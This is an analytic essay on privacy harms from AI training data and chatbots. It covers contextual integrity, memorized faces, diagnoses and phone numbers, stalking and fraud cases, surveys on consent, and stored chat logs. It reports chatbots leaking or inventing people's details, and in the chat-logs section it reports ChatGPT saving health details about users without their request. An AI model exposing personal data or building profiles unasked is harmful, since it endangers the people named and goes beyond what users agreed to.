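Contextual integrity starts with the setting in which people gave the information, before considering consequences. Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, describes a flow of information by its sender, recipient, the person it concerns, the kind of information, and the condition under which it moves, such as confidentiality, consent or legal compulsion. Changing any of these can break the setting's norms. If a hospital model inserts one patient's miscarriage into another patient's note, the fact is unchanged, but it has reached someone with no reason to know it.

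This also explains how public information can be private in some respects. Nissenbaum gives the example of a toll road. Drivers are equally in public whether they pay cash or use an electronic tag, but a cash collector saw each driver for a moment and soon forgot them, while the tag creates a permanent record linked to a credit card. A home address in a county's property records and the same address in a chatbot's answer differ in much the same way.

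The typology and contextual integrity sometimes lead to different conclusions. If Gemini made up the Spanish engineer's number, it passed on no information about him, so little was wrong under contextual integrity, but he still got the calls. The woman who sent him her symptoms lost privacy on either account, because health information meant for a clinic reached a stranger. A patient whose old heart tracings lead a model to miss a heart attack may suffer physical harm even though nobody has learned anything about him. The typology is therefore more useful for describing damage, and contextual integrity for explaining why people object before any occurs.

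A standard objection to contextual integrity is that it judges new practices by old habits, and Nissenbaum partly agrees. She treats a broken norm as a warning, then asks whether the new flow of information serves the purposes of the setting. Sending hospital notes to the developer of a diagnostic model might serve patients' health, but selling them to a life insurer would not.

### The three kinds of detail compared

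| | Face | Diagnosis | Phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person change it? | No | No, though an illness may end and a doctor can correct a mistake | Yes, by telling everyone who uses the old one |
| What ties it to them? | The likeness itself, for people who know them or can find their photographs with a face search engine | A name, or enough other details in the record | Anyone who dials it reaches them, even without a name |
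| Who would want it? | A stalker who knows only a name, a thief trying to log in, someone trying to name an anonymous record | An employer, an insurer, a former partner | A former partner, a scammer, customers who think it belongs to a business |
| What could they do? | Recognize the person in the street, find their name and online profiles, try to fool a face login | Refuse a job or insurance, tell others, threaten to tell | Call at all hours, pretend to be the person's bank |
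| What help exists? | Deletion of stored templates, lawsuits in Illinois over scans made without consent | Doctors' duty of confidentiality, limits on employers' medical questions, special protection in European law | Blocking callers, getting a new number, asking the website or chatbot company to remove it |

A phone number is the easiest of the three to replace, but someone can misuse it within minutes because they don't have to work out whose it is. A home address is just as easy to use and much harder to change.

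The harm from a leaked diagnosis depends mostly on whether it can be linked to a name. A stranger who reads a record that mentions HIV learns nothing about any particular person until something connects the record to someone. After that, no remedy works well, because a court can't make an employer forget the diagnosis, even if it orders the employer to pay damages.

A face reveals little on its own and is dangerous mainly because it connects a person's other records. It is also less certain than a diagnosis or phone number, because many reconstructed faces don't resemble the target.

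These details do more harm when they leak together. Few people could identify a patient from a near-copy of a brain scan, but readers of the CommonPool caption could identify a sick child directly because it gave the child's full name and condition.

False details can hurt people too. If a model invents a phone number that belongs to someone, that person can get the same calls as if the model had memorized it. An invented diagnosis does harm if somebody believes it. American defamation law has long let people recover damages without proving a loss when someone falsely says they have a sexually transmitted disease, as Citron and Solove note.

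### What exposure has led to outside AI

Unwanted calls are the best-documented result of chatbots giving out people's details. The evidence for worse consequences is from cases outside AI, where the details came from a government office, a data broker, an acquaintance or a hacked company.

The stalking cases are the gravest. Citron and Solove recount that a stalker murdered an American actress in 1989 after a private investigator obtained her home address from California's motor vehicle records. In another case, the data broker Docusearch had someone call a woman under a false pretext to get her workplace address, then sold it to a man who killed her. New Hampshire's highest court held that a broker must take reasonable care not to expose people to such risks, because stalking is a foreseeable use of its service. In 2009, a man posted an online advertisement with his former girlfriend's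 photograph and sent her address to someone who answered it and then raped her.

These cases show that an address can be the final piece of information an attacker needs, but not how often that happens. In the first two cases, each buyer wanted a particular woman's current address and paid someone to find it. Futurism's test of Grok suggested that a chatbot that searches the web can do a similar job. A model's parameters are a much poorer source, and an address stored there may be years out of date.

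Fraud is far more common and usually less severe. Citron and Solove cite a US government survey of victims of identity theft in 2012. About 36% reported moderate or severe distress, 4% reported significant problems with family or friends, and 1% reported significant problems at work or school. A phone number alone rarely lets a thief open an account in someone's name, but the passports and social security numbers in CommonPool might.

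A fraud is hard to trace to a particular leak. Some people quoted in Which?'s *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI*, a British survey, said criminals had scammed them after getting hold of their data. They may be right, but most people's details have leaked from several places, and victims who sue after a data breach often can't show that the breach caused the theft.

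The evidence on discrimination after health disclosures is the weakest. After news broke that the gay dating app Grindr had shared users' HIV status with analytics firms, users told reporters that they would stop entering it on any dating app, according to Citron and Solove, because they feared that employers or others would hold it against them. This is evidence of fear and changed behavior, not of lost jobs. US law limits the medical questions that employers may ask applicants and bars them from requesting genetic information, but a rejected applicant seldom learns what the employer knew. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that such discrimination is rare.

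### Not knowing whether one is in a model

Worrying about a leak can also harm people before anyone misuses their data. *Understanding Users' Security and Privacy Concerns and Attitudes Towards Conversational AI Platforms* (2025) found that users worry that a chatbot will memorize what they type and reveal it to other users. They can't easily check, because few companies let outsiders search their training data. The artist whose medical photographs were in LAION-5B found them only because that data set was public and searchable.

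Some companies make the problem worse. A social media user quoted in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of complaints about AI, tried to stop a platform from training on private messages. The company asked for screenshots showing that its models had the user's personal information. The user pointed out that the models would have to violate their privacy before the company would accept an objection.

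People disagree about whether such worry is a harm, and South Korea's Supreme Court has held that anxiety without actual damage does not entitle people to compensation. An alarming news story can frighten as many people as a real leak, so if fear alone were enough, a company could owe damages for a risk that hardly exists. But fear can also be reasonable. Someone whose unusual X-ray helped train a small hospital model has more cause for concern than someone mentioned once on a web page. Hospitals can spare many patients the worry by telling them which projects use their records.

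### How people judge the use of their data

Survey results on attitudes to AI training vary widely with the question. Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, asked 212 members of the public and 76 AI researchers and developers whether companies should be able to train on public data without explicit consent. Among the public, 90% were against it and 4% in favor, compared with 64% against and 31% in favor among the researchers and developers. The respondents were mostly European volunteers and the question was largely about copyright, so the 90% doesn't measure concern about privacy. PPC Land reports that in a 2025 survey of 10,000 internet users by Usercentrics, which sells consent software, 59% were uncomfortable with companies using their data to train AI.

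People are much more willing to contribute to medicine. In *Public Awareness of and Attitudes Toward the Use of AI in Pathology*, a survey of 1,518 people in Britain, 84% supported using de-identified health data to develop AI when the developer was a public body such as a university, and 57% when it was a commercial research organization. Only 45% trusted commercial organizations not to use the data for something else, so at least 12% supported commercial use without that trust.

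*Enabling secure and self determined health data sharing and consent management* cites a finding that 79% of Germans would share anonymized health data for research. In *Health data sharing in Germany*, only about 43% said they would share their health data with public research institutions, and 66% would not share it with technology companies. The gap probably comes partly from the word "anonymized" and partly from naming the recipient.

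*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) showed each participant 30 invented situations in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations, and varied the recipient, the purpose, the anonymization and whether anyone had asked for consent. According to the summary in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (Taheri, Carrington and colleagues, 2026), safeguards such as anonymization mattered more to the 300 participants than how trustworthy the recipient was. This doesn't necessarily contradict the British survey, which promised de-identification in every case, so the recipient was the main thing left to judge.

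Much of this support therefore depends on a promise of anonymization that may fail. In *Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research*, members of eight British focus groups considered anonymization essential but doubted that it works for people with rare conditions, and the research on unusual patients suggests they are right.

### Consent, fairness and medical benefit

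The simplest ethical argument against training on people's data is that they never agreed to it. *Enabling secure and self determined health data sharing and consent management* cites research in which people preferred, by 88% to 12%, a system that uses their health data only if they opt in.

The strongest reply is that consent is only one way to make a flow of information legitimate. A witness in court must answer even without consenting, and Nissenbaum treats consent as one condition among many. Many patients seem to agree. *Stakeholders' perceptions of personal health data sharing*, a review of earlier studies, reports that 76% of participants in a British study would share data without explicit consent, and that 64% in Singapore would share de-identified health data without being asked to consent to each study. Consent also works poorly for records that involve several people, such as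 wedding photographs and chats.

This reply is convincing for well-protected medical research, but it doesn't excuse Scatter Lab, which had an account for every app user and could have asked them plainly. For pictures of people who never had an account, *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes consent assemblies, in which a data protection authority brings together a group of affected people to question the developers and decide on behalf of the rest. Someone who disagreed with the assembly's decision still wouldn't have consented, but would at least have been represented by people who understood the question.

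A separate complaint is that some people bear the risk while others benefit. Patients with unusual scans are the most exposed, but a company may earn the money. *Trust and trade*, a commentary on the sale of health data, argues that patients distinguish sharply between uses that benefit the public and opaque commercial uses.

Unusual patients may also have the most to gain from memorization. Feldman's argument implies that a model that retains rare cases does better on later patients like them. If a hospital left those cases out, or hid them with strong differential privacy, the model would probably work less well for that group. But the benefit goes to the group, and the patient whose scan leaks may never need the model. A patient who does return might even get a worse diagnosis because the model has memorized the old scans. The argument also applies only where retaining a detail is useful.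 Storing a private person's phone number in a chatbot has no plausible public benefit, so a developer loses very little by filtering such numbers out before training.

The argument for training medical models on patient records is that leaving the records unused also harms people. After Li and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on hospital records, it ranked the correct diagnosis first for about six more of every 100 test patients, although a doctor might have reached many of those diagnoses anyway.

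Nissenbaum argues that confidentiality serves health care, because a person with a stigmatized disease may not seek treatment without it. If the disease is infectious, other people also suffer. The reaction of Grindr's users shows that people do withhold health information after a breach of trust, so a serious leak could undo some of the health benefit that a model brings patients. Nobody knows how many people would avoid doctors because of a model. The benefit justifies training the model but not leaking the records. A hospital can restrict who may use a model trained on its notes, and can check artificial scans for copies of real ones before publishing them.

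### Chat logs and profiles

Mireshghallah and Li object that research on memorization has drawn attention away from larger privacy harms. They used an AI model to sort 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 by the problem each addressed.

| Problem | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Models leaking training data | 48.4% |
| Exposure of users' conversations by the companies that hold them | 43.6% |
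| Inferring hidden details, such as where someone took a photograph | 5.8% |
| Leaks through AI agents and the documents they can read | 2.0% |
| Gathering a person's scattered details from the web | 0.2% |

The last row consists of about three papers. The problem it covers includes Grok combining people's addresses with their relatives' names.

The objection is strong for people who use chatbots. A chat log is complete, and it usually belongs to an account with a name or email address. Mireshghallah and Li report that more than 370,000 conversations with Grok became searchable online after users pressed a button to share them. Chatbots also build profiles of users. Taheri and colleagues cite an analysis of what ChatGPT had saved about 80 users to personalize its answers. The saved entries included health information for 35% of the users, and ChatGPT had created 96% of the entries without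 a request from the user.

Stored chats have already had serious consequences for their writers. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) describes a woman in Florida whom police arrested in September 2026 after Anthropic reported her messages to Claude about attacking a sheriff's office. Such a report may prevent a killing. In 2025 OpenAI suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but didn't tell the police, and the account's owner killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. But Cheon and colleagues found that none of six large American AI companies disclosed exactly when it reports users, or whether it tells them afterwards.

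The count of papers supports only part of the objection. Exposure of conversations gets almost as much research as training data does, although Mireshghallah and Li say much of that research concerns decentralized systems that the big chatbot companies don't use. The neglected problems are the last three in the table. Mireshghallah and Li's first category is also broader than memorization, because it includes attribute inference and research on defenses such as differential privacy.

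Chat logs and training data also put different people at risk. Chatbot users can decide what to type, even if they misjudge what happens to it. The children in LAION-5B and the former partners in Iruda's messages never had that choice, and better rules for chat logs wouldn't have helped them.

The two problems overlap when companies train on conversations. By September 2025 the major chatbot companies had made this the default for most consumers, according to Mireshghallah and Li. They cite a finding that fine-tuning typically raises memorization from 0–5% to 60–75%. Keeping fewer conversations and training on fewer of them would reduce both the risk of a breach and the risk that a model repeats what someone confided.
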